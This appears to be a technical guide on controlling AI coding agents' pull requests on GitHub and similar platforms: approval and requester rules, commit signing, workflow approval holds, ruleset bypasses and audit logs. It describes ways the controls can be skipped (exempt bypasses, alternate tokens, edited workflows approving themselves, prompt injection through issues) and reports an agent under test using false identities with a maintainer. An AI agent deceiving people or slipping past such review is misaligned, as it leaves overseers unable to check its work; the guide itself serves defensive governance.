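Suppose Ana asks an agent for the new tax rate and the workflow edit, and the main branch requires one approval but has no path rules. Ben stands for any colleague with write access. "Open" means the documentation is unclear on that point, and the likelier answer follows where possible.

| Account the agent uses | Author shown | Does Ana's approval count? | Is Ben needed? | Are workflows held? |
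|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's bot account | Copilot | No | Yes | Yes, unless an administrator turns this off |
| Claude's or Codex's app inside GitHub | The vendor's app | Open, probably not | Open, probably yes | Open, probably yes |
| Another vendor's app | The vendor's app | Open, probably yes | Open, probably not | Apparently not for Claude's app; open for others |
| Shared machine account | The machine account | Open, probably yes | Open, probably not | Open, probably not |
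| Workflow token | `github-actions[bot]` | Open, probably yes | Open, probably not | Yes |
| Ana's own account | Ana | No, she can't approve | Yes | No |

Ben is certain to be needed in only two cases. When Ana uses Copilot, GitHub records that she asked for the change. When she uses a local agent under her own account, GitHub doesn't identify the agent and treats her as the author. If the agent has a separate account that the requester rule doesn't cover, GitHub doesn't treat Ana as either the author or the requester, so Ben may not be needed. A company that moves an agent out of her account to make its work more visible could therefore end up with less review.

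The company could require two approvals on every pull request. Ana's and Ben's approvals would then be enough for an outside agent's change, but a Copilot pull request would need approvals from two colleagues besides Ana.

Pull requests that `github-actions[bot]` opened with the workflow token used to be unable to run test workflows, so people could accidentally merge them untested, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). Since June, the workflows can run once someone with write access, such as Ana, approves them. Anthropic still warns that GitHub doesn't start workflows for commits made with this token, so a team should check whether its tests run when Claude adds commits to an existing pull request.

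### What the marks on a commit prove

According to GitHub, a commit by Copilot cloud agent has a co-author line, a link to the session log and a Verified badge. Because GitHub runs the agent, the co-author line is good evidence of who requested the change, but it doesn't show that the person read the code.

On other commits, a co-author line is just text in the commit message, so it is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. Some tools let developers leave it out. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, gives settings that name Claude Code as the author and committer and turn off its usual co-author line. The history then still shows that Claude wrote the code. If the line were turned off and the author field named Ana instead, the same code would look as if she had written it herself.

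The session link lets a reviewer see what Copilot did during the task, including the security checks it ran. Ben could use it to check whether Copilot had looked at how the billing code stores invoice dates. The log can help explain a strange edit, but it doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the edit. If a local agent wrote the code, its log may exist only on Ana's machine, where Ben can't read it.

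A Verified badge means that GitHub has confirmed that the commit's digital signature is valid. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and GitHub checks it with the matching public key. Changing the commit afterwards would invalidate the signature. Copilot couldn't sign its commits at first, but now it signs all of them. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, the badge gives confidence that the agent made the commit and nobody has tampered with it.

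The author's name on an unsigned commit is weak evidence of who wrote it. In *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a developer described making a commit that GitHub displayed as Copilot's work. The only sign of a problem was the missing Verified badge. A branch that required signed commits would have rejected the commit.

A signature ties a commit to an account but doesn't show who asked for the commit or whether the code is correct. If an agent on Ana's machine uses her signing key, GitHub marks its commits as verified under her name. A commit signed by Copilot could apply the wrong tax rate to every invoice and still have a valid signature. The badge on a merge commit may come from GitHub's own signature, which doesn't identify who wrote the code.

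Requiring signed commits can make an agent harder to use. In July 2025, Anthropic stopped signing commits by default in its workflow integration, according to release notes reposted in DevOps Actions' *Claude Code Action Official* (2025). Claude would instead use normal Git commands, which should work better with a team's pre-commit hooks (checks that run before each commit). A team that requires signed commits has to turn signing back on.

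On GitHub's website, only a pull request's author can squash and merge it (combine its commits into one) into a branch that requires signed commits. Copilot can't merge its own pull requests, so the team would apparently have to use another merge method.

### Making agents use bot accounts

One remedy is to bar agents from working under personal accounts. Ben would then know from the author's name that he was reading an agent's code, and administrators could set up automated checks for a known list of bots. The company could also withdraw an agent's access without disabling a developer's account.

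Someone has to install each app, check its permissions and keep the list of bots up to date. The ban is also hard to enforce on Ana's own machine. It could discourage her from combining her work with an agent's, for example by correcting a line before she commits the agent's code. Unless the company also has a requester rule that covers these bots, Ana may be able to approve their work herself.

A company could test whether the ban works by sampling tasks it knows agents carried out and counting how many of the resulting pull requests came from bot accounts. It should also check who gave the approvals that counted. If every pull request has a bot author but Ana approved most of those she requested, the accounts are easier to identify, though nobody else has to read the code.

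### Recording the requester

A bot account identifies the agent, so a rule about the requester also needs a record of the person who gave the agent the task. An ordinary commit identifies the change and its author, but a team may also need to know who started the agent, which tools it used and which approvals affected the result. GitLab's *What is secure SCM for AI-generated code?* calls this missing information a "provenance gap". GitLab proposes a composite identity, which links the agent to the person who made the request and checks the permissions of both. If Ana can't read a repository, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to read it either.

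*GitHub Doubles Down on Agentic Workflows*, a post on the developer site DEV, reports that GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an agent's actions and others that identify the user it is acting for. But administrators can use the log only to investigate a change after the fact. For them to block a merge based on who requested the change, GitHub would have to let rulesets use the requester's identity.

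For outside agents, GitHub would also have to get the requester's name from the vendor. If Cursor reported that Ben had asked for a change, GitHub would need a way to confirm that Cursor's user was the Ben with write access to the repository. A mistake could lead GitHub to exclude the wrong person's approval.

As with Copilot's automations, even an accurate record may name someone who had little to do with the request. When Claude runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes the run to a repository user, usually the last person to change the schedule, according to Anthropic. That person may have changed only the time at which the task runs.

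A company could test a requester rule by starting harmless tasks from an issue, a chat and a schedule, with a known person behind each, and checking whether GitHub named the right person and refused to count their approval. A longer trial should measure how often developers switch to agents under their own accounts or ask administrators to bypass the rule. If either becomes common, the records may look better while much of the agents' work goes unrecorded.

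### Declaring AI authorship

Declaring which commits an agent wrote takes less effort, and it works for local agents too. With Tietze's settings, the project's history shows which commits are Claude's and which are the developer's. Ben can then look for the agent's usual mistakes when reviewing its code, and anyone who later investigates a wrong invoice can see who wrote the code behind it.

If Claude Code is both author and committer, the commit no longer names Ana. Her name may still be on the pull request, but someone who reads only the commit history can't tell whom to ask about the commit. A co-author line for Ana would fix this. The team would also have to decide how to label code that she and the agent both edited.

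Declaring an agent's help in a commit doesn't change the account that opened the pull request, so GitHub's approval rules work as before. The company could add a check that requires more review for commits with this declaration, but developers could then avoid the extra review by leaving the declaration out. The company also can't assume that an agent will identify itself honestly. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent under test had used false identities when dealing with a maintainer.

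The company could compare the declarations with its records of who used which agents. The comparison would also help researchers, who may miss agent pull requests that nobody has labeled. Usage records can't show exactly which lines an agent wrote, since a developer may discard its code. But if nearly everyone on the team uses an agent every day and only a few commits mention one, the declarations are too incomplete to base an approval rule on.

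## Whether automated workflows should wait for a person

The account an agent works under also affects whether GitHub runs the agent's code before anyone has looked at it. When the pull request with Ana's tax change opens, the test workflow could start immediately and run the billing code. If the agent's code or its workflow edit is harmful, it may do damage before Ben opens the list of changed files.

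The possible damage depends on what the workflow can access. According to GitHub's documentation, the workflow's temporary token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends, which is within six hours on GitHub's own machines. A workflow can also use secrets the company has stored, such as the key to its cloud account. Anyone who copies that key can use it until the company cancels it.

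The workflow edit is riskier than the billing edit. GitHub normally runs a workflow as written in the commit that triggered it (GitHub, 2026), so an edited workflow can run on the pull request that proposes the edit. Making the platform team the owner of `.github/workflows` doesn't prevent this, because code owners can block only the merge. If the organization still lets GitHub Actions approve pull requests, and the workflow's token has enough permissions, a new step could even submit the one approval that the tax change needs to merge.

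All of this could happen even if Ana means no harm. In a public repository, a stranger could write an issue containing harmful instructions, and she could assign it to Copilot without noticing them. GitHub removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, before passing user input to Copilot, but harmful instructions can also be in visible text. Copilot could also add a malicious package by mistake. GitHub checks new packages against a database of known malware, but this won't help if nobody has reported the package yet.

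### How the workflow hold works

GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person allows them to run. In 2021, it began requiring someone with write access to approve workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request, and in April 2025 it applied the same mechanism to Copilot (GitHub, 2025). GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open source project, even though Copilot works on a branch inside the company's own repository.

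When Copilot pushes its first version of the tax change, GitHub creates the test run but marks it `action_required` and doesn't start any jobs. The merge box shows the waiting run and an "Approve and run workflows" button, which starts the jobs. GitHub tells users to inspect the changes before clicking it, especially any edits in `.github/workflows`. If nobody approves the run within 30 days, GitHub deletes it.

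GitHub describes the release as following a review of Copilot's code, but it requires only a click, so Ana can release the run without opening a file. A script may be able to release it too, because GitHub also announced in 2025 that anyone with the right permission can release runs through its API. A company that automated the release this way would still hold runs, but no person would be involved in releasing them.

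### Who can release the workflows, and how often

GitHub holds workflows when Copilot opens a pull request and each time it pushes further changes. Releasing them starts only the runs that are waiting at the time, so somebody has to release the workflows again after each push. The same applies when Copilot pushes to a pull request that a person opened. If Ben asks Copilot to fix the failing tests on a correction Ana wrote herself, GitHub won't run the tests on the fix until somebody releases them.

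GitHub doesn't explain what happens if Ana pushes her own commit to Copilot's branch. Her push might start the workflows without anyone approving them, and they would then run Copilot's earlier code as well as hers. A team that relies on the hold should try this in a test repository.

Ana can release the workflows on the pull request she requested, because anyone with write access can do so and every requester has write access. GitHub documents no equivalent of the requester rule for releasing workflows. It uses "approve" for both releasing workflows and accepting a pull request, so the two are easy to confuse.

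| | Releasing the workflows | Approving the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| What it allows | The waiting runs can start | The merge can go ahead if the pull request meets the other conditions |
| Who can do it | Anyone with write access | Anyone with write access, except that the requester's approval doesn't count |
| Is Ana's enough? | Yes | No |
| What happens when Copilot pushes again | Someone has to release the new runs | The approval stands unless an administrator has turned on dismissal of stale approvals |

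Microsoft's training material adds to the confusion by saying that someone with write permission must approve a draft before workflows run, and then that the requester "can't approve it". A reader could conclude that Ana, as the requester, can't allow the workflows to run. The material later links the restriction to required approvals, which concern only the merge.

Letting Ana, the requester, release the workflows makes sense if the main danger is an agent that makes a mistake or has been manipulated, because she might notice a strange edit before it runs. It doesn't protect against Ana herself or an intruder in her account. Requiring Ben to release the workflows wouldn't help much against an intruder either, because the intruder could push code as Ana, and workflows on her own pushes start without a hold. It would mainly guard against Ana's carelessness, and the team would have to wait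 for Ben after every push.

Companies that want tighter control can try a feature that GitHub announced in June and that is in public preview. Administrators can specify which people, roles and apps may trigger workflows, and Copilot has its own entry on the list. A developer can then have write access without being able to run workflows. GitHub's announcement doesn't explain how these rules affect the release button, but a trial mode shows what a rule would block before it takes effect.

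### The option to skip the hold

In March 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators allow Actions workflows to run on Copilot's work without a person's approval. GitHub acknowledges in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* that waiting for a person slows down the checking of Copilot's work, and that some teams may prefer faster results despite the risks. GitHub still requires approval by default, but administrators can turn off "Require approval for workflow runs" in the repository's Copilot settings.

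GitHub warns beside the setting that if workflows run without waiting for a person, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access the secrets its workflows use.

The setting applies to the whole repository, so the company can't skip the hold for billing code and keep it for workflow files. If the company turned the setting off to get test results sooner, the agent's edit to the test workflow would also run as soon as Copilot pushed it.

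### Which bots the June 2026 change covers

The title of GitHub's June announcement refers to "bot-created pull requests", but the change covers only those from `github-actions[bot]`. It loosened the rules for these pull requests. Their tests previously couldn't run at all, but now they can run once a person releases them, as with Copilot's pull requests.

The hold applies when a workflow uses its token to open or reopen a pull request or to add commits to one. Using the token to add a label, edit the description or close the pull request doesn't start any workflows. In May, *Document GITHUB_TOKEN pull request workflow approval behavior* (salmanmkc and Clark) marked the change as available on github.com but not yet on Enterprise Server.

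According to GitHub's documentation, developers can avoid this hold by having the workflow use a GitHub App's token or a personal access token instead of its own. Suppose Ana's company runs Claude Code in a workflow. GitHub holds the tests on Claude's pull request if the workflow uses its own token, but runs them immediately if it uses the token of the company's app. The code could be the same in both cases, so the choice of token is a poor guide to whether a person should look at it before the tests run.

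Since July, GitHub has also held workflow runs in public repositories if it identifies them as potentially malicious (GitHub, 2026). Someone with write access has to release them while signed in on the website, so a script with a stolen token can't do it. Because this hold depends on the run rather than the bot, it could catch a dangerous run from an agent that works under a developer's account. But GitHub hasn't disclosed how it detects such runs or how often it stops harmless ones, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). The hold won't help Ana's company if its billing code is in a private repository.

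### What the waiting costs

Most complaints about the hold on Copilot's pull requests concern delay. Developers expect the tests to start automatically, and GitHub's troubleshooting topics include workflows that don't run after Copilot pushes. Some developers also object to having to approve the workflows again after every change they request, even when they have already merged Copilot's earlier work.

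Suppose Copilot pushes five versions of the tax change, because Ana asks for corrections or a test fails, and each test run takes eight minutes. The table leaves out the time Copilot spends writing code.

| How quickly Ana releases the runs | Waiting for a release | Waiting plus tests |
|---|---|---|
| The hold is off | None | 40 minutes |
| She watches the pull request and takes 2 minutes each time | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
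| She is doing other work and takes 25 minutes each time | 2 hours 5 minutes | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| As above, but the last push comes at 5 p.m. and she releases it at 9 a.m. | 17 hours 40 minutes | 18 hours 20 minutes |

The hold adds very little delay if Ana is at her desk watching the pull request. But people often use agents so they can do something else in the meantime, and then most of the delay is the time it takes somebody to notice the button.

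Ana could save time by releasing only the last of the five versions, since the earlier ones will never be merged. However, Copilot would get no results from the company's workflows until the end, so a failure that the first run would have revealed might affect all five versions.

The company also has to make the tests a required check. If it doesn't, Ben could approve the pull request and Ana could merge it before anyone has allowed the tests to run.

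A second objection is that people will release the workflows without reading anything. If Ana has ten pull requests like this one in a week, she has to release runs 50 times, which would take two and a half hours if she read for three minutes each time. She would probably read the first few carefully and then start clicking as soon as the button appeared, especially if the previous 40 changes had been harmless. TechRepublic warns maintainers not to release suspicious runs just to clear the queue. The temptation is likely to be greater with Copilot's runs, because GitHub holds all of them, not only those that look suspicious.

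Holding back a project's tests may also seem pointless to opponents if Copilot's code has already passed them. According to GitHub, Copilot can run the project's tests and style checks before it pushes, in its own environment with restricted internet access.

But the company's workflow may have access to things that Copilot's environment doesn't, such as a cloud key, so the same code can do more harm there. And if Copilot's earlier tests caught most of its mistakes before it pushed, Ana loses less by waiting for the second set of results.

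### What attacks on workflows show

The main evidence for the hold comes from attacks that reached workflows by other routes. Supply-chain attacks spread malicious code through software that other projects depend on. In a July 2026 article on these attacks, GitHub describes a year in which malware reached hundreds of open source projects. Many of the attacks began when someone took over a maintainer's account or exploited a project's workflows.

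One common weakness involves `pull_request_target`, a setting that starts a workflow when someone opens a pull request. GitHub introduced it in 2020 so that projects could run trusted workflows on outsiders' contributions. Such a workflow has access to the repository's secrets and its usual token permissions, unlike an ordinary test run on a stranger's code. This is safe if the workflow only adds a label, but if it also downloads and runs the stranger's code, that code gets the same access.

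GitHub (2026) reports that the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents was a workflow that ran code from a fork's pull request before a maintainer had agreed to merge it. An attacker who opens such a pull request can use that code to plant altered files in the cache that workflows share. When a more privileged workflow uses those files, the attacker can steal the credentials for publishing the project's packages. The next release can then carry the malware to everyone who installs it.

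In June, GitHub changed `actions/checkout`, the standard step for downloading a repository's code in a workflow, to block the most common forms of this mistake. GitHub also stopped less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache.

These attacks show that a pull request can cause serious harm without being merged, so a strict rule for approving merges isn't enough. They are weaker evidence for making Copilot's workflows in particular wait for a person, because the attackers used forks or stolen accounts. A stranger can open a pull request from a fork, but only someone with write access can start Copilot. To attack through Copilot, the stranger would have to get harmful instructions into material that a developer gives it, and Copilot would have to follow them.

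Teams that are impatient with the hold can also make the same mistake. Some developers suggest moving the tests to `pull_request_target` so that they start without waiting for a person's approval. The tests would then have access to the repository's secrets while running code that nobody had read. GitHub's June change may not prevent this, because it concerns code from forks and Copilot's branch is in the main repository. An administrator who can't accept the delay would do better to turn off the hold itself and limit what the workflows can access.

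### Running tests without secrets

GitHub restricts the workflows that run on pull requests from its own bot Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses. According to GitHub's documentation, these workflows run as if the pull requests came from a fork, with a read-only token for the repository and no access to secrets. A malicious package could still run during the tests, but there would be much less for it to steal.

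Copilot's workflows don't seem to get the same treatment, since GitHub warns that without the hold they could gain write access or reach secrets. The company could set up something similar itself, because the billing tests can use invented invoices instead of customer data and don't need to change the repository. GitHub advises giving the workflow token the least access it needs, which developers can set with the `permissions` key in the workflow file.

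This arrangement is weak because the agent can edit the workflow file. On a pull request from a fork, GitHub normally refuses write access regardless of what the file specifies. Copilot's branch isn't a fork, so the agent could apparently edit the file to request a more powerful token. It could also request any secret that the company has stored for the whole repository, so leaving the cloud key out of the test workflow isn't enough to protect it.

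The company can solve the problem with secrets by moving them into a deployment environment, which is a named destination, such as production, with its own secrets and rules. An administrator can require a chosen person or team to approve every job that uses the environment, and the job receives the secrets only after that approval. If the agent added a step that used the production key, the step would wait for approval from Carla on the platform team, even if Ana had already released the tests. GitHub has announced changes that make the rules for environments match the workflow code that actually runs.

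Carla's job would be much easier than Ana's. The company deploys only after a merge, so no test on an open pull request should need the production key. If Carla received a request for the key from such a test, she would know something was wrong without reading the billing code. These requests would also be rare, so she would be unlikely to approve one out of habit.

The company has a better case for skipping the hold once its secrets are in an environment. It should first turn off approvals by GitHub Actions, so that an edited workflow can't approve its own pull request. The edited workflow might still obtain a token that can write to unprotected branches, and even a read-only token would let it copy the company's private code and send it elsewhere. GitHub is testing a firewall for workflows, but so far it records outgoing traffic without blocking it.

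In a repository like Ana's, where agents often change workflow files, making workflows wait for a person's approval is probably worth the delay. There is little reason to do so in a repository of help pages with no secrets and a simple spelling check.

### How to measure whether the hold prevents harm

A company can't learn much from its own incidents. Suppose one in 100,000 of Copilot's workflow runs would leak a secret if nobody checked it first. A team that approves 50 runs a week would take about 38 years to reach 100,000 runs. Only GitHub has enough runs to compare repositories that keep the hold with those that skip it. It would have to account for other differences between them, since cautious teams probably keep the hold and also store fewer secrets where workflows can reach them.

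GitHub could also record how many of Copilot's runs people release, how long people take to release them, and whether they open the changed files first. The number of unreleased runs would be less useful by itself, because a developer may have spotted a danger or forgotten about the pull request. GitHub would need to ask for a reason when someone refuses a run, then check how many of the refused changes could have leaked a secret or altered the repository.

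A company could run a smaller experiment in a few weeks. It could prepare 40 pull requests in a test repository and give ten of them a workflow step that sends a fake key to a server the company controls. Developers would handle them along with their normal work, knowing that a test might happen but not when. If they released nine of the ten without comment, the hold would be taking up time and stopping almost nothing. If they caught eight, the company would have a good reason to keep the hold, at least until it could repeat the test after developers had released a few hundred harmless runs.

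## How exceptions and administrator overrides weaken the rules

The workflow hold protects nobody once an administrator turns it off. Required approvals, path rules and limits on machine approvals also work only while GitHub applies them to whoever pushes or merges. Agents increase the pressure for exceptions because they can't always meet rules that people can, and because waiting for a colleague's approval uses up some of the time that agents save.

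Some vendors ask for exceptions too. Mintlify, which hosts documentation sites, can merge changes to a customer's main branch automatically. According to Mintlify's *Configure automerge*, the customer must add Mintlify's app to the bypass list of every ruleset that covers the branch, so that review and status check requirements don't block the merge.

### How Copilot got an exception for unsigned commits

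Copilot couldn't sign its commits at first. It could open a pull request in a repository that required signatures, but the pull request couldn't be merged, as typed-sigterm reported in *Copilot Coding Agent's commits are unsigned, PR merging blocked*. Another commenter called this a significant obstacle for organizations that required signatures in all their repositories, and pointed out that GitHub's other bots could sign their commits.

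Some teams dropped the requirement that commits be signed. In *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a developer describes turning it off for everyone to accept a Copilot pull request, after finding no way to exempt only Copilot. The developer considered signing the least important of the team's security measures, since the team also had code review and automated security scans. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require All Commits To Be Signed* likewise rates a missing signing requirement as a low-severity problem.

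By November 2025, GitHub was automatically disabling Copilot coding agent in any repository with a rule the agent couldn't meet. That month, GitHub announced a narrower solution in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, which let administrators add Copilot to a ruleset's bypass list and keep the rules for people.

In April 2026, Copilot began signing all its commits, so it no longer needed an exception to rules requiring signed commits. GitHub didn't mention removing existing exceptions when it announced the change. Unless an administrator updated the settings, Copilot stayed on the bypass lists, and teams that had dropped the signing requirement remained without it.

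Some old entries may still be needed, because GitHub warns that Copilot may fail other rules about commit metadata, such as the wording of commit messages. In *Changing the initial commit from Copilot Coding Agent*, a user complained that the agent's first commit was always called "Initial plan", which broke the team's rules for commit messages.

A company can avoid this uncertainty by recording why it made each exception and when to review it. If nobody remembers the reason, an administrator can remove Copilot from the list in one repository and give it a harmless task to see whether it still needs the exception. Other agents may still need exceptions. In *Add GPG signing support for Vercel Agent code review commits*, a user of the hosting company Vercel wrote that their team had to rewrite and force-push the agent's commits to get around the same problem.

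### What a place on the bypass list allows

Bypass permission on GitHub applies to a whole ruleset, although GitHub presented the November change as a way to exempt Copilot from specific rules. If one ruleset requires signatures, an approval and passing tests, an agent on its bypass list can skip all three.

The exception applies only to actions taken by the account on the list. Suppose the company lists an outside agent's app in the default mode, "Always allow". If the app has write access, it can push to the main branch without opening a pull request, or merge its own pull request without an approval. But if Ana merges the agent's pull request and she isn't on the list, she should still need Ben's approval, because the merge is her action.

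GitHub doesn't explain whether an agent's exception still covers its commits when a person merges them. For a squash merge, GitHub requires every commit on the branch to meet the main branch's metadata rules, so Copilot's "Initial plan" commit could block Ana's merge even if Copilot has an exception. A team should try such a merge in a test repository before relying on an exception.

An exception for Copilot is less dangerous than one for an outside app, because GitHub separately prevents Copilot from pushing to the default branch or merging pull requests, while an outside app may have no such limits.

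### Bypasses and exemptions

In September 2025, GitHub added a ruleset bypass mode called "Exempt". GitHub describes an ordinary bypass as a "break glass" action, which someone has to take explicitly and which shows prominently in the audit records. An exemption instead "silently skips enforcement". According to GitHub's *Setting ruleset bypasses for repository migrations*, GitHub doesn't evaluate the ruleset for an exempt account.

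| Mode | What the listed account can do | What an auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Push directly or merge without meeting the rules | GitHub evaluates the rules and records the bypass |
| For pull requests only | Merge without meeting the rules, but only through a pull request | The pull request and the audit log |
| Exempt | Push or merge without GitHub evaluating the rules | The push or merge, but presumably no bypass |

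If the company adds an agent's app to the bypass list as "Exempt", the app can merge the tax change without Ben's approval, and GitHub gives no warning. The "For pull requests only" setting would at least leave a pull request for Ben to read afterwards. To make his approval necessary, the company would have to remove the app from the list.

Since May 2026, administrators have also been able to list individual accounts, though only in rulesets that belong to a single repository. This is much narrower than listing the write role, which would exempt everyone who can ask Copilot for a pull request. But if the company lists a machine account that its agents share, the exception applies to every agent anyone runs under that account.

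### Why signatures and approvals need separate rulesets

Suppose the company uses an outside agent called `invoice-agent` that can't sign commits. An administrator could add it to the bypass list of the ruleset that protects the main branch. In simplified form, the ruleset would look like this:

```
Ruleset: Main branch
  Status:   active
  Requires: signed commits
            pull request with 1 approval
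            passing tests
  Bypass:   invoice-agent (always allow)
```

The administrator wanted to excuse the agent from signing, but has also excused it from review and tests. Two rulesets for the same branch avoid this:

```
Ruleset: Signatures
  Status:   active
  Requires: signed commits
  Bypass:   invoice-agent (always allow)

Ruleset: Reviews and tests
  Status:   active
  Requires: pull request with 1 approval
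            passing tests
  Bypass:   nobody
```

GitHub combines the rules from both rulesets, so the agent can skip the signature but still needs a pull request, an approval and passing tests. According to Mintlify's instructions, an exception in one ruleset doesn't carry over to another. If any ruleset doesn't list Mintlify's app as an exception, the app can open a pull request but can't merge it.

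If GitHub blocks Ana from merging the unsigned commits, the company could have `invoice-agent` merge them after Ben approves. The agent would still have to meet the review rules and would bypass only the signature rule.

Some organizations divide their rules this way. Findy Network's *Managing GitHub Branch Protections* (2024) describes a repository where a release bot can push version updates directly to the main branch. A separate ruleset with an empty bypass list stops everyone, including the bot, from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Code scanning service accounts* explains how to exempt an app from a ruleset that requires scans by CodeQL, GitHub's security scanner. To exempt a service account, a team has to open a support ticket, which leaves a record of who asked.

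### When an administrator merges without approval

Separate rulesets don't help if the people who manage them can bypass them. Branch protection exempts administrators by default, and in most small and medium-sized teams the administrator is also a developer, as Kaschimer (2026) points out in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*.

Suppose Ana is an administrator and asks Copilot for the tax change. The requester rule stops her approval from counting, but as an administrator she can merge the change without any approval. The company can prevent this by applying branch protection to administrators too.

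An administrator's exemption from the rules extends to any agent that uses her credentials, so a coding agent on her machine could push directly to the main branch. She could use a separate account for administration and keep its credentials away from the agent.

A ruleset applies to administrators unless they are on its bypass list. But a repository's administrator can edit its rulesets, so Ana could add herself to the list or briefly disable the ruleset while she merges. An organization-level ruleset is harder to get around because, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*, nobody can edit it from the repository's settings. Someone with permission to manage the organization's rulesets could still change it.

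### Rules that only record violations

GitHub lets administrators test a ruleset in "Evaluate" mode, which records whether each action would have passed or failed but doesn't block any. Before requiring two approvals for billing code, for example, the company could use this mode to see how many agent pull requests the rule would have stopped.

The danger is that nobody switches the ruleset to "Active" afterwards. Ana could then merge the tax change with one approval, and GitHub would record a failure without stopping her. Xygeni's *Ineffective GitHub ruleset*, the documentation for a security company's automated check, treats a ruleset in this state as a weakness, along with one that is disabled or that privileged users can always bypass. New rulesets also start out disabled and have no effect until an administrator changes their status.

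A company moving from branch protection to rulesets should keep the old rules until the new ones are active, since GitHub can enforce both at once. If it deletes its branch protection while the new ruleset is still in "Evaluate" mode, which doesn't enforce rules, pull requests won't require any approvals.

### When an exception is justified

Some exceptions make a company safer. Suppose the tax change goes live with the wrong rate late on a Friday, every new invoice overcharges a customer, and Ben is asleep. If Ana can bypass the approval requirement, she can merge a correction in minutes, and Ben can review it on Monday. Without a bypass, she might disable the ruleset and forget to turn it back on. Setting her bypass to "For pull requests only" would still require her to open a pull request, so Ben would have one to review.

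Migrations are another good reason to allow an exception. When a company moves repositories to GitHub with GitHub's import tool, checking rulesets against all the old data can take so long that the migration fails. GitHub still evaluates the rules under an ordinary bypass, so it recommends an exemption instead. The exemption covers only the import tool's own pushes, so GitHub considers it safe to leave in place afterwards.

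Exceptions for trusted automation are harder to judge. In *Can we have "Allow specified actors to bypass required status checks" settings?*, a user on GitHub's forum argued that some automated jobs have good reason to push to a protected branch without review and shouldn't need administrator rights to do it. Letting one app bypass the rules is safer than making it an administrator. A bypass is easiest to justify for a script that only updates a version number, because the team knows in advance what the script will write, whereas a coding agent's changes are much less predictable.

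Sometimes an exempt app enforces the rules itself. Mergify sells a merge queue, which tests pull requests and merges them in order, and asks customers to exempt it from every ruleset on the branches it handles. Mergify copies GitHub's merge conditions into its own, so if GitHub requires one approval, Mergify waits for at least one approving review. The customer then relies on Mergify to apply the rule correctly. If Mergify only counts approving reviews, it might accept Ana's approval of a pull request she asked Copilot to write. GitHub wouldn't count that approval. Customers that use both Mergify and Copilot should test this case.

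### How to find agent changes that skipped approval

Organizations can look for missing approvals in several GitHub records. GitHub's *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (August 2026) describes a dashboard that shows organizations which repositories have the most bypasses and lets them download the figures. At the repository level, the dashboard also shows which accounts bypass the rules most often. The audit log has more detail on individual events, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*.

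| What to check | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who bypassed a ruleset, and which rule | Rule insights |
| Whether an administrator overrode branch protection | `protected_branch.policy_override` in the audit log |
| Whether someone changed a bypass list or a ruleset's status | `repository_ruleset.update` in the audit log |
| Whether someone changed the number of required approvals under branch protection | `protected_branch.update_required_approving_review_count` in the audit log |
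| Whether an agent opened or reviewed a pull request | The `actor_is_agent` field on those events |

An audit is more thorough if it starts with the agents' merged pull requests and checks whether each has the approval the company intended. Searching only for bypasses would miss changes that merged while a rule was disabled or in "Evaluate" mode, and probably changes by exempt apps. An auditor can use the pull request's ID to match its creation event with its review and merge events. The review event has no field for the outcome, so the auditor has to open the review to see whether it was an approval or only a comment.

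The auditor also needs to know who asked for the change. Each Copilot commit lists that person as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). If Ana is the co-author and the only approver, the pull request merged without the approval from a second person that the company wanted.

The next step is to find out which rules applied on the day of the merge. Administrators can see changes to a ruleset from the last 180 days and download earlier versions, according to GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*. The downloaded file leaves out the bypass list, so a company that keeps these files as audit evidence should save the list separately.

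Even when the log shows a bypass, the auditor may have to work out what happened. Panther, which sells security monitoring, includes in its *GitHub Audit logs queries* a search for what else the same user did around that time. If Ana's local agent used her account, its activity also appears under her name, so the auditor would have to ask her which actions were the agent's.

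## How GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps treat the same agent change

GitLab's audit log can name an agent and the person it acted for, so if Ana's company used GitLab, the auditor might not have to ask her which actions were the agent's. On Azure DevOps, an outside agent could open the same change under its own account, and no documented approval rule would connect the change to Ana.

These differences affect whether Ben has to read the change. Suppose the company tries the same repository on each platform and requires one approval on the main branch. Ana asks an agent to add the new tax rate and edit the automated test workflow, which GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps call a pipeline.

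| Question | GitHub | GitLab | Azure DevOps | Bitbucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the author approve? | No | Not by default | Only if a setting allows it | Not checked |
| May someone who added commits approve? | Yes, but a setting excludes the last to push | Yes, but a setting excludes all committers | Yes, but a setting excludes the last to push | Not checked |
| Is the requester recorded and barred? | Yes for Copilot; undocumented for outside agents | Yes for GitLab's own agents, except on scheduled runs | No such rule documented | Not checked |
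| Can a bot's approval count? | Copilot's can, if administrators allow it | Undocumented for GitLab's AI reviewers | Copilot's can't; undocumented for other bots | Not checked |
| Can paths demand named reviewers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not checked |
| Do pipelines wait for a person? | Yes for Copilot, by default | Single jobs can; otherwise not checked | Yes, if the build policy is set to manual | Not checked |
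| Who can override the rules? | Administrators by default under branch protection; accounts on a ruleset's bypass list | By default, the merge request's creator; also accounts exempt from a policy | Anyone with a bypass permission | Not checked |
| Which paid plan is needed? | Team or Enterprise Cloud for push rules; otherwise not checked | Premium for approval settings, Ultimate for approval policies | None named for branch policies | Not checked |

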